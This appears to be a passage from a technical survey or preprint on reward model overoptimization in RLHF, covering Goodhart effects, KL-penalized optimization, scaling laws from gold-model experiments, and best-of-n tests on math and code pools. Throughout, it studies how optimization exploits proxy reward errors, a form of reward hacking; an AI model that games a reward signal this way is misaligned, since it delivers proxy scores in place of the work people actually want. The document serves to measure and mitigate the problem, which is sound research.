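Reversing the proxy's ranking of the worst half of answers lowers the average gold score slightly under gentle optimization and has no noticeable effect under strong optimization. Reversing its ranking of the top half makes the average gold score rise and then fall back toward 0.5, the starting model's average. Zhang and colleagues found that a proxy that ranks only the top 10 percent correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. They concluded that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward answers.

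The damage depends on which answers get into the top group. Reversing the order of the best 10 percent can lower the result by at most 0.1 points, because every answer in that group is better than the other 90 percent. The earlier fault in the top tenth did much more damage because terrible answers had the highest proxy scores.

The assumption that P is a function of G also rules out noise. Two answers with the same gold score must get the same proxy score, so all points on the residual plot lie on a curve and there is no regressional Goodhart. The formula still works with noise if Q(u) replaces f⁻¹(u), because the weights depend only on the proxy score. But the conclusion about high-reward answers needs qualifying. In "worst c% wrong", the proxy confuses poor answers with one another but never places one above a good answer. With noise, a few poor answers can get extremely high scores and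 dominate the result. The proxy must therefore be accurate at the top of its own range, which includes not scoring bad answers that high.

### What the gap costs

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a formula for the loss from optimizing the proxy instead of the gold score, with the same penalty λ in both cases. With R for the residual G − P, the loss in average gold score for a given prompt is

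Cov(G, w × [1 − e^(−R/λ)/m]).

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. The weight an answer gets when the optimizer uses the gold score is w = e^(G/λ)/E[e^(G/λ)], and m is the average of e^(−R/λ) over the gold-optimized model's answers. The formula follows because reweighting the answers changes their average gold score by the covariance between gold score and weight. Optimizing the proxy replaces e^(G/λ) with e^(P/λ), which equals e^(G/λ) × e^(−R/λ), and the loss is the difference between the two covariances.

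If R is the same for every answer, e^(−R/λ) equals m and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the effect of a residual depends on its size relative to λ. Overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies the answer's weight before normalization by about 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0). The proxy score equals the gold score except on 1 percent of all answers, which are bad but have a proxy score of 2. At λ = 1, optimizing the proxy gives an average gold score of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for optimizing the gold score. At λ = 0.5, the two averages are 0.78 and 0.88. At λ = 0.2, they are 0.25 and 0.99, because the overrated 1 percent grows to three quarters of the proxy-optimized model's answers.

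The paper also proves that the loss is at most the standard deviation of the gold scores times the root mean square of the residuals, times a constant that depends on λ. In this example, the constant would have to be at least 7 at λ = 0.2. So when the penalty is weak, a small typical residual does not ensure a small loss.

Large residuals don't always cause harm, either. Suppose the proxy score is exactly half the gold score. The residuals are then as large as the proxy scores, but optimizing this proxy with a penalty of λ gives the same model as optimizing the gold score with a penalty of 2λ. The loss in the formula comes only from weaker optimization, and a smaller λ would remove it. Calibrated residuals would all be zero in this case, so they reflect this better than raw residuals do.

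The same problem affects other comparisons at equal λ. In the example with the overrated 1 percent, optimizing the proxy at λ = 0.2 moves the model 3.0 nats from its starting point, while optimizing the gold score moves it 0.65 nats. A comparison at equal KL divergence would separate the proxy's errors from the strength of the optimization.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use their bound to show that averaging k reward models reduces the loss in proportion to 1/√k. This requires independent reward models whose errors on each answer average out to zero, and the authors leave systematic bias to future work.

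### Errors that do no harm

These formulas describe an optimizer that reaches the ideal solution. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead analyzed policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, and found that some errors are harmless or even useful. Policy gradient methods change a model's probabilities in small steps. In the simplest version of their setting, the logit of an answer y (its log-probability up to a constant shared by all answers) grows at the rate

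π(y) × (reward of y − current average reward),

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer. An answer gains ground quickly only if its reward is above average and the model already gives it fairly often.

Two kinds of error therefore have little effect. An answer with a proxy score below the starting average will usually lose probability, so the size of the error in its score rarely matters. The exception is an excellent answer that the proxy underrates, because training would push the model away from it. Errors on answers that the model almost never gives also matter little at first. But the proof covers a limited training time, and the starting probability below which it holds shrinks exponentially as that time grows. An overrated answer that is rare at the start may still come to dominate the model's output if training is long.

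The helpful errors involve mediocre answers. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer (G = 0.6) half the time, the best answer (G = 1) 1 percent of the time, and each of 49 bad answers (G = 0) 1 percent of the time. The average gold score is 0.31, so training on the gold score raises the mediocre answer's logit at a rate of 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 0.69 ≈ 0.007. The mediocre answer gains so much faster that the best answer initially becomes less likely. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the best answer is the only one with an above-average reward, and its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can delay training for an arbitrarily long time, so a proxy that underrates them can raise the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself would.

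This is compatible with the loss formula, which can also give a negative number. With the same answers and λ = 0.2, the ideal solution has an average gold score of 0.62 with the true scores and 0.72 when the mediocre answer is scored 0. But the second solution is further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 2.1 instead of 0.6. At equal KL divergence, no proxy can beat the gold score in the ideal solution, because reweighting by e^(G/λ) gives the highest average gold score possible at its KL divergence. An error can help at equal KL divergence only when training falls short of that ideal, as PPO and GRPO did in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests.

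Shang and colleagues proved their results for a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, so the results may not carry over fully to language models. They found some support in practice. Versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each mistake is typically predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, though their correlation with those results was sometimes still weak. Rewarding partly correct answers could also hurt training if the starting model gave them much more often than fully correct ones.

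On a residual plot, an underrated mediocre answer appears as a large positive residual at a low proxy score. An underrated excellent answer appears on the same side of the plot, and training against the proxy would make it less likely. The analyst can tell the two answers apart by their gold scores, but needs the starting model's probabilities to judge how much either error will affect training.

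## Experiments with a reward model as the gold standard

Testing this theory requires gold scores for answers with very high proxy scores, and human graders can rarely label enough of them. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by using a large reward model instead of human graders. It could score any answer they generated, including those with the highest proxy score out of 60,000, and many later experiments on overoptimization copy the design.

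### Replacing the graders

Gao and colleagues used the setting of InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The prompts were instructions of many kinds, and versions of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on human-written examples answered them. The gold standard was an InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion (6B) parameters.

The gold reward model labeled pairs of answers to the same prompt, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10 percent for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller models but excluded them because they did little better than guessing.

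The labels contained no noise, so the proxies' errors came from their limited size, data and training. But a label looked the same whether the gold scores differed by 0.01 points or by 3, so the proxies couldn't learn how strong each preference was, and their scores came out on the wrong scale. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores after the experiments.

They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In most experiments the optimized model had 1.2B parameters.

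### Two laws for the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R(d) be the average gold score, which is zero at the start. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about n = 150, and return to its starting value at 16 nats, or about n = 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near the start. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes this problem, but the new formula extrapolated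 much worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) and found that the formula still predicted the gold scores well. This is good evidence that the law describes average gold scores in this setting, though it doesn't show why they fall.

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every size and only β changed. More training data helped too, but proxies of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't raise the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

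### How the gap behaved

Both laws describe only the gold score. Predicting the average residual, gold minus proxy, would also require a law for the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues couldn't find one that fit well. Under best-of-n, the average proxy score is close to a straight line in d but bends down slightly, and a linear fit worked poorly. Their fits also underestimated the proxy scores at high KL divergence for both methods. The laws can therefore predict where the gold score will peak, but not the size of the residual at that point.

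Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when the average gold score is plotted against the average proxy score than when it is plotted against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning still has a larger gap between the two scores at first, meaning that its proxy score has to rise further to achieve the same gold score, but its gold score later reaches a higher peak.

The early difference suggests that reinforcement learning does more than select high-scoring answers from the starting model's output. The two curves would coincide if both methods only changed how often each proxy score occurred, and if the gold score rose linearly with the proxy score, with the same slope on every prompt. Either the calibration curves bend or vary between prompts, or reinforcement learning changed the answers in ways that the proxy score doesn't capture, but we can't tell which from the averages.

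Gao and colleagues also compared optimized models with 1.2B and 6B parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. They interpreted this gap as a sign of how far a model exploits the proxy, so by this measure the larger model exploited it about as much as the smaller one. They tested only these two sizes.

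At any given KL divergence, a KL penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores by raising the proxy score without measurably changing the gold score. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

### Reading the coefficients as Goodhart effects

Gao and colleagues proposed that α and β correspond to different Goodhart effects. The average proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, and the gold score would rise linearly with slope α if β were zero. They interpreted the difference between these two slopes as regressional Goodhart. They attributed the downward bend, measured by β, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves toward answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies have a smaller β, which on this interpretation means they are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

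In the normal-error model, gold scores and errors are independent and normal, so the expected gold score of the best-of-n winner is proportional to the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Dividing that maximum by d gives 1.28 at n = 2 and 1.35 at n = 60,000, so the gold score rises almost linearly with d and β is close to zero. The downward bend that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from something outside this model.

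A positive β need not come from extremal Goodhart, because independent heavy-tailed errors, or normal errors that are larger for bad answers, can also make the gold score fall under best-of-n. Part of β also arises because the proxy score itself curves slightly as a function of d. If the gold score were exactly half the proxy score everywhere, it would curve too, even though the proxy worked equally well at every score. This part is probably small, since Gao and colleagues found much lower values of β for proxy scores than for gold scores.

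The slope difference has a more serious problem, because it depends on the scale of the proxy scores. Matching the gold model's preference probabilities shrinks a noisy proxy's scores in much the same way as the calibration line f(P) does. Suppose the gold score and the noise both have a variance of 1 within each prompt. Regression would multiply the proxy scores by 0.5, and matching the probabilities multiplies them by about 0.42. The average gold score then rises by about 1.2 points for each point of rescaled proxy. Ordinary normal noise would therefore leave no shortfall at all, and a proxy slope greater than α would need another explanation. (This assumes that Gao and colleagues matched the probabilities on the same gold scale that they used in their plots.)

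The laws also describe averages over many prompts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) objects that comparing average proxy and gold rewards misses differences among high-reward answers, which have more influence on training. It instead compares the full distributions of the two rewards, which would reveal a few huge errors that are lost in an average. However, the two distributions can match even if different answers get the highest proxy and gold scores, so calculating residuals requires paired scores for individual answers.

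The averages do show that the calibration curve falls for some prompts, since the gold score couldn't otherwise fall under best-of-n. Best-of-n only selects from the starting model's answers, and the proxies were trained on answers from the same kind of model. The answers it selected at n = 60,000 were unfamiliar only because they were extremely rare. Reinforcement learning showed a similar decline at similar proxy scores, so overoptimization may not require entirely new kinds of answers.

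Gao and colleagues' reading also has a consequence that experimenters could test. Suppose developers stop k − 1 times during reinforcement learning to train a new reward model on fresh labels. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, each of the k stages covers a distance of d/k, and the total gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The fresh labels add βd log k to the gold score and leave the α term unchanged, so they help only with the part attributed to extremal Goodhart. Confirming this experimentally wouldn't prove the attribution, though, because if the errors were heavy-tailed noise specific to each reward model, a new reward model would have different errors and the gold score would probably improve too.

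In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall without a separate proxy. They trained models directly on preference data with methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The reinforcement learning law fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fit about equally well, so a good fit to either formula is weak evidence about the mechanism behind the decline.

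### Does normal noise predict overoptimization?

Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of answer pairs that they rank in the right order. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, asked whether accuracy predicts the result of optimization, and used the normal-error model to work out what to expect. Under normal noise, the average gold score of an optimized model, divided by its average proxy score, should equal the slope of the calibration curve. (Both averages are measured from the pool's average.)

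Wen and colleagues calculated the link between accuracy and this slope numerically, but it also has a simple formula: accuracy = 1 − arctan(σZ/σG)/π, where σG and σZ are the standard deviations of the gold scores and the noise. For any n, the same model predicts that best-of-n selection with the proxy improves the gold score by ρ times as much as selection with the gold score itself, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores.

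| Accuracy | Slope of gold against proxy | Slope of the residual | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | −0.90 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.35 | −0.65 | 59% |
| 75% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 71% |
| 80% | 0.65 | −0.35 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.10 | 95% |

To test the prediction, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped at random. They used each model as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They ran best-of-n with n up to 1,280 on 2,733 prompts, and also ran PPO.

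Accuracy and the share of possible improvement had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Several pairs were far from the predicted curve. As n grew, gold scores hardly fell when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but they fell noticeably for nearly all proxies when it was trained with 15 percent of labels flipped. Wen and colleagues concluded that regressional Goodhart dominated in the first case and that more complex Goodhart effects influenced the second.

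The outliers are weaker evidence than they look, because Wen and colleagues normalized the reward scores before calculating the ratio of gold to proxy. If they divided each score by its own standard deviation, normal noise would give a ratio equal to the correlation, which is in the last column of the table. At an accuracy of 75 percent, the ratio would then be 0.71 instead of the predicted 0.50, even if the model were exactly right. The absence of a decline in the first case isn't specific to normal noise either, since the gold score could also level off without falling under Laplace noise.

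A better test is to swap which model in a pair is the gold standard and which is the proxy. Accuracy stays the same, because it measures how often the two models agree. If their scores are jointly normal with the same correlation on every prompt, the share of possible improvement under best-of-n should also stay the same. Wen and colleagues plotted these shares for all pairs and saw no obvious symmetry. This counts against the normal model, though they didn't report how much of the asymmetry could be due to chance.

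They also looked at which comparisons are most useful for testing a reward model. Accuracy best predicted the PPO results when measured on pairs with one high-ranked and one middling answer, and the best-of-n results when measured on pairs with one middling and one poor answer. They suggested that the proxy's accuracy among the best answers matters more for PPO because PPO optimizes more aggressively. Calibration error, the average difference between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies, barely predicted the results, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is not surprising, because stretching all the proxy scores changes the calibration error without changing which answer wins.

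### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the coefficients depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to this question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

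Their theory assumes that gold scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A KL divergence of K then allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), the same square-root growth as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a share p of these would suit any given prompt. The best of 2pM normal draws is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization can add little, so the peak gold score should grow with √(log M).

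For the 0.6B proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, and the difference from √(log M) was not statistically significant. The two curves are nearly the same over this range. As M grows from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55 and never differs from a straight line in log M by more than about 4 percent of that rise.

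When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise to the labels, which flipped about a third of them, log M fit slightly better than √(log M) for the 0.6B proxy. With exact labels, √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. The experiments show convincingly that returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly, but the evidence for the square root is mixed.

The theory doesn't explain why gold scores fall after the peak, because it uses an ideal proxy, whose score for each answer is the expected gold score given all the comparisons. Under the theory's assumptions, any method that chooses answers using only the comparisons and the prompt gets an average gold score equal to its average proxy score. The average residual stays at zero however strong the optimization, so gold scores level off without falling. A decline requires a proxy that uses its data poorly, for instance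 by giving very high scores to answers about which the comparisons provide little information.

Aouad and colleagues also checked the assumption of normal gold scores on four prompts. The gold scores were skewed left on all four, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Such scores usually have a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution. Four prompts are too few to tell whether this is typical. If it is, errors in the proxy are more dangerous than the normal model implies, because an extreme proxy score is then more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent answer.

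### What a gold model cannot show about people

In these experiments, the gold model's score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation, since human labels can differ from what people want and their setup leaves that difference out. They also warned that reward models may make similar errors, and residuals can't reveal errors that the gold model and the proxy share.

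Experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the size difference imitates how human preferences are too complex for a neural network of limited size to capture. But a large model can share training data, architecture and biases with a small one, and another model's preferences may be much easier for a proxy to learn than a person's. The gap between gold and proxy scores could then be smaller than with human graders.

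The gold model can also fail on optimized answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32B gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which story was better. The judge agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues then used smaller judges to train story-writing models and had the gold judge rate the stories. With one 4B judge, the trained model's gold rating peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. The researchers caution that agreement on human-written stories doesn't make the gold judge reliable on stories from an optimized model. A falling gold rating could therefore mean that the stories got worse or that the gold judge misjudged an unfamiliar style.

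Human comparisons suggest that the decline itself is real. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) optimized models to different degrees against a reward model and asked people to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. As in the gold-model experiments, light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with people's preferences. These results also describe whole models, so they don't show which summaries caused the decline.

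People also disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments, while a gold model is consistent. The simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reproduced the overoptimization seen with human labels only after the researchers varied the annotators and added random noise. The researchers suspected that inconsistent human labels produce worse reward models, which are then easier to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues saw a decline even with perfectly consistent labels, so noise isn't always necessary. But the decline may begin earlier with human labels than it does in experiments without noise.

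Residuals are harder to measure when human graders replace the gold model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization used synthetic gold scores, partly because human graders are slow and expensive and find it hard to give an answer a single number. The paper tests its own method in what it calls a realistic setting, but it uses GPT-4o to imitate the human judges and reports ratings for whole models. Those ratings can show that one model's answers are better than another's, but they don't give a residual for each answer.

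## Tests on fixed pools of answers that can be checked

A program can grade some answers without a human or a gold model, by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution or by running code on test cases. Researchers can then get a gold score for every answer, including those with the most extreme proxy scores.

The usual design fixes the answers in advance. A language model writes many answers to each question, the program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), and several reward models score each answer. Researchers can then estimate the calibration curve and the best-of-n result for every n up to the pool size, without running any new optimization. Because the reward models all score the same answers, any difference in their results comes from their scores.

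The preprint *Whether or Where?* uses this design to look for reward models that fail at the top of their range. Its tests cover simulated proxies, mathematics problems and a public collection of graded answers.

### Ranks and tail excess

The raw residual G − P means little here, because gold scores are 0 or 1 while a reward model's scores might run from −20 to 15. The researchers therefore replace each proxy score with its rank among the answers to the same question, since best-of-n depends only on that rank.

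Their main measure, tail excess, is the average correctness of the top-ranked answers minus that of all answers to the same question, averaged over questions. Suppose a question has 32 answers and 16 are right. If three of the four highest-scoring answers are right, the tail excess is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25. If only one is right, it is −0.25. Tail excess is an average residual from a very crude prediction that ignores the proxy and gives every answer its question's average.

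A positive tail excess means a random pick from the top band is more likely to be correct than a random pick from the whole pool, but correctness may still decline within the band as the proxy score rises. A tail excess clearly below zero is more informative, because it rules out independent noise as the only source of error.

### Simulated proxies

The researchers first checked the theory on artificial data. They spread gold scores evenly between −√3 and √3, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and added nine kinds of error. They scaled each kind to give six correlations between proxy and gold, from 0.5 to 0.95. They repeated this with yes-or-no gold scores and with normally distributed ones, for a total of 162 combinations. Another 12 used normal errors whose size rose or fell steadily with the gold score. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 questions with 512 answers each.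 They counted a decline only if the gold score fell by a statistically significant amount between its peak and n = 512.

| Error (gold scores spread evenly) | Combinations | Declines by n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 0 |
| Laplace | 6 | 0 |
| Student-t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | 24 | 24 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 | 0 |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | 6 | 0 |
| Normal, larger for very good and very bad answers | 6 | 0 |
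| Normal, larger for better answers | 6 | 0 |
| Normal, larger for worse answers | 6 | 4 |

The distribution of the gold scores also affects the number of declines. The first six rows of the table contain 24 declines in 54 combinations. With yes-or-no gold scores, the same errors caused 28 declines, and with normally distributed gold scores they caused 17.

A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest-tailed errors, the best n rose from 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at 0.95, and the loss by n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 points.

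The most worrying results come from the simulations in the last row of the table, where the errors on the worst answers were about seven times as large as those on the best. At a correlation of 0.5, the gold score peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by 1.94 points. No answer can score above √3 (about 1.73), so best-of-512 ended up worse than a random choice.

At a correlation of 0.8, the gold score still fell by 0.60 points after peaking at n = 32, although the proxy ranked 82.8 percent of pairs correctly. A proxy with the same correlation but normally distributed errors of constant variance would rank only about 80 percent correctly, yet its best-of-n results would never decline as n increased, so choosing between the two by ranking accuracy would mean picking the worse one.

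These simulations confirm that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show how often real reward models make such errors.

### Mathematics problems

For the first test on real answers, the researchers used the pools of 256 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for each problem in MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems). Four open reward models scored every answer once with the question and once without it. Three came from the Skywork family, and the fourth was the 8-billion-parameter Tulu.

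When the reward models saw the question, accuracy never fell significantly by n = 256. Without the question, it fell significantly in only one of eight cases, Tulu on MATH-500. The researchers then ran two more versions of that case, one with the question replaced by "[Question omitted]" and one with each answer paired with a different question.

| What Tulu scored | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% | Best n tested | Loss by n = 256 |
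|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Answer alone | 58% | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |

Only the loss of 0.060 is statistically significant (95 percent interval 0.032 to 0.088). Tulu's tail excess was almost as high in the placeholder version, which also left out the question, as it was with the question. This is evidence against the simple explanation that Tulu can't recognize a correct answer without the question.

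The two versions also differ in format. With the placeholder, Tulu received a user's message followed by an assistant's reply, as it normally would. In the failing version, the answer was the user's message and there was no reply. This unusual format is the more likely cause of the failure, although it didn't hurt every reward model. The largest Skywork model had a tail excess of +0.101 on answers alone, compared with +0.084 with the question.

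We can rule out independent noise as the cause of Tulu's failure, because the 95 percent interval for its tail excess runs from −0.048 to −0.013. The failure resembles extremal Goodhart in that a reward model probably received input unlike its training data. However, the experimenters changed the format of every answer, whereas in extremal Goodhart selection leads to unfamiliar answers. The fault also wasn't confined to extreme scores, since a peak at n = 3 or 4 means that the calibration curve turned down at around the 75th percentile.

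The grading program may explain part of the failure. It looks for a final answer in a box, and Tulu's top 1 percent of answers in the failing version were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the others to have a boxed answer. Some may have had correct mathematics in the wrong format. The top 1 percent were also slightly shorter than the rest, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the result.

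Other researchers have found declines on similar problems without changing the format. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) used pools of 4,096 answers per question from three other language models, scored by four other reward models. On GSM8K, MATH, and MMLU questions in science and mathematics, accuracy under best-of-n typically rose and then fell as n increased to 1,024. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports a rise and fall on GSM8K. A pool of 256 answers would miss a decline that starts at a larger n, but the choice of reward models could also explain the difference in results.

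### Failures in code

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the public data for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The data contain 32 answers to each of 2,555 questions in mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Four language models wrote the answers, and programs checked them. The preprint reports the tail excess of 13 reward models on each of the five tasks, measured using the top four of the 32 answers.

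Of these 65 combinations of task and reward model, six had a negative tail excess. All six were on MBPP+, the programming task.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 4 of 32 | Best n tested | Loss by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
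| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

With Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, best-of-n worked best at n = 1, where the reward model isn't used. With Starling, best-of-32 chose a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than a random pick would.

Eurus was the only one of the 65 combinations in which accuracy rose and then fell significantly. The rise must have been small, because a random pair of programs contains one right and one wrong at most half the time, and Eurus ranks only 54 percent of such pairs correctly. Going from one draw to two could therefore add only about 2 percentage points. After falling 5.9 points, its accuracy was probably also below that of a random choice.

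These results don't fit regressional Goodhart with independent noise. Most of them don't fit extremal Goodhart well either, because four of the six reward models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Those four tended to score wrong programs higher than right ones across the whole range, and best-of-n increased the effect of this bias. Eurus and Skywork-Llama come closer to the extremal pattern, but they ranked programs only slightly better than chance.

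The wrong programs that these reward models scored highest were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to run without syntax errors, to include a description of the function and to come with an explanation outside the code, but they contained fewer examples and tests.

In the same data, Frick and colleagues found that a crude comparison scorer that rewards verbosity ranked the correct program higher in only 31 percent of MBPP+ pairs, so the longer answer was usually the wrong one. A reward model that gives extra credit for length or explanation could therefore make mistakes at every score. This would be causal Goodhart, but nobody has tested it by changing the length or style of the same programs.

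The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs from Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs from Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between language models, so the averages in the table describe one mixture of programs. All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

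In 2024, Frick and colleagues plotted accuracy against n and saw it decline for many reward models on MBPP+. The preprint adds estimates of how large and how certain the declines are. Because it uses the same data, it doesn't independently confirm that code is especially risky.

The choice of questions may also affect the results. Frick and colleagues removed most questions that a language model answered correctly less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time. The pools therefore provide little evidence about very hard questions, where correct answers are rare and developers have the most reason to use a large n.

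### Capping n on held-out questions

A developer who finds a negative tail excess could use a smaller n. To test this, the researchers split the questions for each task into two halves. If the tail excess was negative in the first half, they capped n at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 gave the highest accuracy there. Otherwise they kept n at 32. They measured the result on the second half, so that a lucky choice of n would not inflate it, then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

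The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32 across all 65 combinations (95 percent interval 0.19 to 1.68). The six combinations with a negative tail excess gained 9.2 points (5.2 to 13.8) and account for essentially all of the overall improvement. The gains for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, while those for Skywork-Llama and InternLM2-1.8B did not.

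For Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, the improvement came from no longer selecting by reward score, so it isn't evidence that choosing n carefully can make up for a bad reward model.

A softer method, which picks randomly among all 32 answers, did about as well as the cap. It gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the answer's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. The researchers chose λ on one half of the questions and tested it on the other. The method raised accuracy by 0.68 points overall and by 9.16 points in the six combinations, where the cap raised it by 9.24 points.

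The method left n at 32 where the tail excess wasn't negative. Using n = 1,000 could still be unsafe in those cases, because no pool of answers can guarantee results for n larger than the pool. With 32 answers per question, averaging over the top four can also hide a fault confined to the top 1 percent.

### Comparison with ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as tail excess did. There were 130 cases to predict, one for each half of the questions in each of the 65 combinations. In nine of them, a cap chosen on one half gave a significant improvement on the other half. Eight of these were in MBPP+ and one was in the science questions.

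They compared three predictors by AUC, the probability that a predictor assigns higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the cap helped than to one where it didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Average precision, in the last column, measures how often the cases with the highest predicted risk are real failures. Random guessing would give about 0.07.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval | Average precision |
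|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 | 0.825 |
| Low ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the highest proxy scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 | 0.057 |

The difference in AUC between tail excess and ranking accuracy is 0.012, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.042, so it could easily be zero. The interval for the difference in average precision also includes zero. Both predictors correlated weakly with the size of the improvement, at 0.254 and 0.258.

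Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the researchers calculated them by resampling combinations of task and reward model, but all 13 reward models scored the same programs on MBPP+. Eight of the nine improvements were on MBPP+, so the comparison mostly shows that both measures can detect a reward model that is bad at judging code.

A proxy can rank answers well overall and still have a bad tail, as the simulated proxy with 82.8 percent ranking accuracy did. None of the 65 real combinations had this problem, since every reward model with a negative tail excess ranked at most 54 percent of pairs correctly. The problem may be rare in practice, or it may show up only in larger pools.

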